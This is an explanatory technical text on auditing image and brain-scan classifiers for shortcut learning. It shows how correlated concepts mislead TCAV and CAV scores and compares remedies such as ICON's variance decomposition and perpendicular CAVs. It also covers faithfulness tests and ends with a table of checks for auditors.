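The hospital tag was easy to test because it was unrelated to the other concepts, but people's characteristics are usually correlated with each other. For example, a brain-scan classifier might use only a person's sex. One layer produces a number a, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the logit is 3a. The auditing dataset contains 100 men and 100 women. Seventy of the men and 30 of the women have a high income, but the scans contain no information about income beyond its correlation with sex.

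The average of a is 0.4 for people with a high income and −0.4 for the rest, so the difference of means is 0.8 for income, compared with 2 for sex. Scaling both differences to length one gives the same CAV. Each concept then has a sensitivity of 3 and a TCAV score of 1, although the classifier uses only sex. A much weaker correlation would give the same result if the dataset were large enough to estimate the direction.

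Two checks would expose the error. On held-out people, a threshold on a identifies sex perfectly but income only 70% of the time. Among men alone, the difference of means for income is zero. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, similarly advise estimating a shortcut's CAV from images of a single class. For grass, that means comparing cows on grass with cows elsewhere, which removes the correlation between grass and "cow" but not any correlation between grass and daylight among the cow photographs.

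Correlation also affects networks trained to recognise concepts. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks on pictures of three-dimensional shapes in which a cube and a torus always appeared together or not at all. On test pictures without this correlation, the networks were 100% accurate for the torus but only 44% accurate for the cube, so they had apparently learned to report a cube whenever they saw a torus. This error would not have shown up on an ordinary test set with the same correlation.

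### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues introduced in 2026, scores all the concepts together so that they compete for the same evidence. It asks how much of the variation in a layer's activation each concept explains:

1. Record the activations for the auditing dataset. Add the true label, or outcome, to the list of concepts, and rescale every concept and every activation entry to mean zero and standard deviation one.
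2. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activation entries that have the largest possible covariance. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract what each sum explains from its own set of variables and look for another pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Within each pair, order the concepts by the size of their weights. Credit the first with all the variance it explains in the activation sum, the second with whatever it adds, and so on.
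5. Add up each concept's credits and divide them by the layer's total variance.

The shares of all the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to 1. In the brain-scan example (leaving out the outcome for simplicity), sex explains all the variance of a and income adds nothing. If the auditor forgets to include sex, income's share is 0.4² = 16% and the other 84% is unexplained. The auditor can tell from the large remainder that something is missing, but couldn't tell this from a TCAV score of 1 for income.

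### Simulated images and skin photographs

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on simulated images. Only 15 of 100 concepts affected the images. The researchers could set each concept by hand and measure how much of a layer's variance resulted, so they knew its true importance. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares of importance, so an error of 0.22 means that 22% of the importance went to the wrong concepts.

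| Layer | ICON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Each audit used 500 images and 30 concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance scores of the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12 under a linear readability test, and by a factor of at most 1.2 under ICON.

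The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true importance is a share of variance, which readability and TCAV scores are not designed to estimate. Partial R², the drop in explained variance when a concept is removed from a regression on all the concepts, is a fairer comparison. It was the best alternative to ICON at the last hidden layer and slightly better than ICON at the logit, so an auditor interested only in the output can use ordinary multiple regression.

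The clean skin-cancer classifier described earlier was trained without the microscope artefact, yet the readability test assigned the artefact up to 12% of the importance. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers across all nine auditing datasets, while the CAV scores stayed high. For a second artefact absent from training, a time stamp that appeared mostly alongside the microscope, ICON's score again stayed below 1%. The CAV score was about 9% when the CAV was computed as a difference of means, and varied between 0.5% and 11% across auditing datasets when it was computed as a classifier's normal.

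Low scores alone don't show that ICON works, since a method that always returned zero would get them too. But ICON's scores also rose when the shortcut was real. The researchers trained further classifiers with the microscope in 10 to 90% of the melanoma images, and its share at the logits rose from about 0 to 43% of the total for all concepts and classes. The classifiers gained at most 7 percentage points of accuracy from the microscope, so a share of variance should not be read as a share of correct answers.

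The correct value for the clean classifier is assumed to be zero. This may be wrong, because networks can respond to patterns absent from their training data, as they do to masks. Pasting the microscope into photographs and recording the change in the logits would show whether the clean classifier responds to it.

ICON identified sex as the main concept behind a classifier that predicts binge drinking from brain scans, a case where nobody knew which concepts the classifier relied on. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (guessing gives 50%). This drop supports ICON's result, although the retrained network is not the one they audited.

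### Where ICON can mislead

When two concepts share variance, ICON assigns it to whichever contributes more. This prevents false alarms but can hide a real shortcut, particularly when the outcome contributes more than the shortcut does. For example, a layer might hold a single number, 0.6 × animal + 0.5 × grass. Animal is 1 if the photograph shows a cow and −1 if not, so it is the same variable as the outcome "cow". Grass is 1 if the photograph shows grass and −1 if not. Half of the photographs show a cow and half show grass.

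| Correlation between cow and grass in the auditing dataset | ICON's share for "cow" | ICON's share for grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 8% |
| 0 | 59% | 41% |

Removing the grass lowers the number by 1.0 in both cases, and removing the cow lowers it by 1.2. With correlated data, ICON makes grass look almost irrelevant. The result is also fragile. The covariances that determine the order are 1.00 for cow and 0.98 for grass, and if sampling error reversed them, grass would get 88% and cow 12%. In an uncorrelated auditing dataset, the order makes no difference.

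A concept can also account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. If six of a layer's ten entries encode only grass, ICON gives grass a score of 60%, even if the next layer multiplies all six by zero. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers up to the logits, then confirming the result with a separate test.

ICON is linear, like an ordinary CAV, so it may miss a concept that occupies several clusters. The variance it misses is counted as unexplained, along with variance from concepts the auditor left out, and ICON cannot separate the two. In a network that predicted age from brain scans, age and 30 other concepts left about 22% of the variation in the prediction unexplained. That could reflect an omitted shortcut, a real sign of ageing or a nonlinear relationship.

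### Making CAVs perpendicular

Another response to correlated concepts is to correct the CAVs themselves. In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate all the CAVs together and penalise pairs that are not perpendicular:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Here L_CAV measures how poorly the CAVs fit the activations, the rows of C are the CAVs, and CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities. When all the CAVs are perpendicular, CCᵀ equals the identity matrix I and the penalty is zero. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

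The CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and on average they still separated images with and without the concept nearly as well as before. Some CAVs improved, such as "pale skin", and others got worse, with "young" declining the most. With a very large α, the CAVs stayed perpendicular but lost much of their connection to the concepts.

In a more practical test, the researchers planted a shortcut by putting a time stamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the stamped images and a tenth of the rest. To suppress the shortcut, they subtracted the component along the time stamp's CAV from the activations. With the ordinary CAV, this helped only slightly on stamped images and considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the corrected CAV, the network did well on both. A map of the ordinary CAV highlighted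 both the box and the stamp, while a map of the corrected one highlighted mainly the stamp.

That is good evidence that the corrected CAVs help remove a shortcut, but Erogullari and colleagues did not test whether they give better reliance scores. Perpendicular directions need not be the right ones, because grass is usually green and a network may well represent grass and green in overlapping directions. In the brain-scan example, where sex and income have the same CAV, the penalty has to move at least one. If the layer had a second, irrelevant number and both CAVs turned by 45 degrees in opposite directions, the sensitivity to each would be 2.1. The score for sex would be too low, and income would still look important.

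The researchers monitored separation as a proxy for whether the CAVs pointed in the right direction. Paired images like those of Pahde and colleagues would be a better check on the corrected CAVs.

### Tests that flatter an explanation

Researchers often judge a set of automatically discovered concepts by whether they can reproduce the classifier's output from it. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that common versions of this test are too lenient, because a complicated formula linking the concepts to the output can reproduce the output even when the explanation does not account for it. Tests that instead delete concepts have the familiar problem that the altered input may be unlike anything the network has seen.

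The tests were checked with three explanations of one ResNet-50. The first was the last layer's weights, which reproduce the output exactly. The second kept the directions of those weights but gave them random importances, and the third was completely random. The table shows how often each test recovered the classifier's label.

| Explanation | Test that trains a network on the concepts | Test that rebuilds the activation | Weighted sum of the concepts |
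|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct directions, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Completely random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The first test gave the random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. It trains a network with about a million parameters, which can presumably recover the label from random directions. The second test did not detect the random importances because it never uses them.

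Kumar and Ahuja propose the weighted sum, which needs no training. It also recovered 97.5% of the labels with random importances, so they compare the probabilities of all the classes as well. Their error measure runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. It was 0 with the layer's own weights and 0.86 with random importances.

By this measure, none of seven concept-discovery methods was faithful to the same network. The best had an error of 0.195, and one that recovered 98.9% of the labels had an error of 0.63. The test is demanding because most of the methods look for concepts in images of one class, and the test applies those concepts to images of every class. It also covers only the last layer. The layer's own weights got a perfect score although they contain no named concepts, so a perfect score does not mean that an explanation is understandable.

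An auditor cannot run this test on TCAV or the CDS, because neither provides a formula for the output. But the idea that a random explanation should do worse than a real one applies to any score.

### When counterexamples are scarce

Planted-shortcut experiments usually include plenty of images in which the shortcut does not match the label. Delzer and Bender re-implemented several methods for correcting shortcuts and tested them under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation between shortcut and label that was also present in the validation images. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that do not. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data to break the correlation. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by another team would be valuable.

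Most of the methods require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis is meant to identify these images automatically by grouping similar attribution maps. In an illustration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red, and the maps formed one group for colour and another for shape. But the technique struggled with more complex features and very rare counterexamples, which are common in practice.

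Scarce counterexamples also made the choice between corrected models unreliable. If a validation set has only ten cows away from grass, and a classifier's true accuracy on such cows is 70%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the better of two classifiers could easily score lower. An auditor comparing how much the classifiers rely on grass has the same problem and should collect or create more counterexamples first.

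### Five checks for a score

An auditor can run four of the following checks on a finished cow classifier. Only the planted shortcut requires training new models.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | Score CAVs built from random sets of photographs | The score for grass is within their usual range |
| Absent concept | Paste a date stamp onto most of the cow photographs in the auditing dataset and few of the others, then score it | The stamp scores well above zero effect, although adding it doesn't change the logits |
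| Decorrelated auditing set | Select photographs so that grass is equally common with cows and with other animals | The score for grass changes sharply |
| Planted shortcut | Train models with and without a known shortcut and score them all | The scores of the two groups overlap |
| Repeated runs | Redraw the example images, masks and random seeds | The sign or the ranking of the concepts changes |

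Random concepts are a weak test on their own because they have no systematic connection with the label. The date stamp is a harder test because it correlates with "cow" in the auditing dataset, although the classifier should not depend on it. A score that indicates dependence on the stamp may be measuring that correlation. For methods that estimate a CAV, balancing the photographs by daylight and scenery as well as by animal would remove more of these correlations.

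Repeated runs matter most for concepts with little effect, because their scores can change sign from one run to the next, but repeated runs do not detect a bias that is the same in every run.

The planted shortcut should resemble the one under suspicion. A score that detects reliance on a hospital tag may miss reliance on a blurred background, so success with a tag is weak evidence that the score would detect reliance on grass. For the cow classifier, an auditor could paste animals onto new backgrounds to make two training sets. In the first, 95% of cows but few other animals would stand on grass, and in the second, grass would be equally common with all animals. The auditor could train five networks on each set, then swap the backgrounds of test images to confirm which networks rely on grass. If the score were unrelated to that reliance, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five networks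 with the shortcut scored above all five without it.
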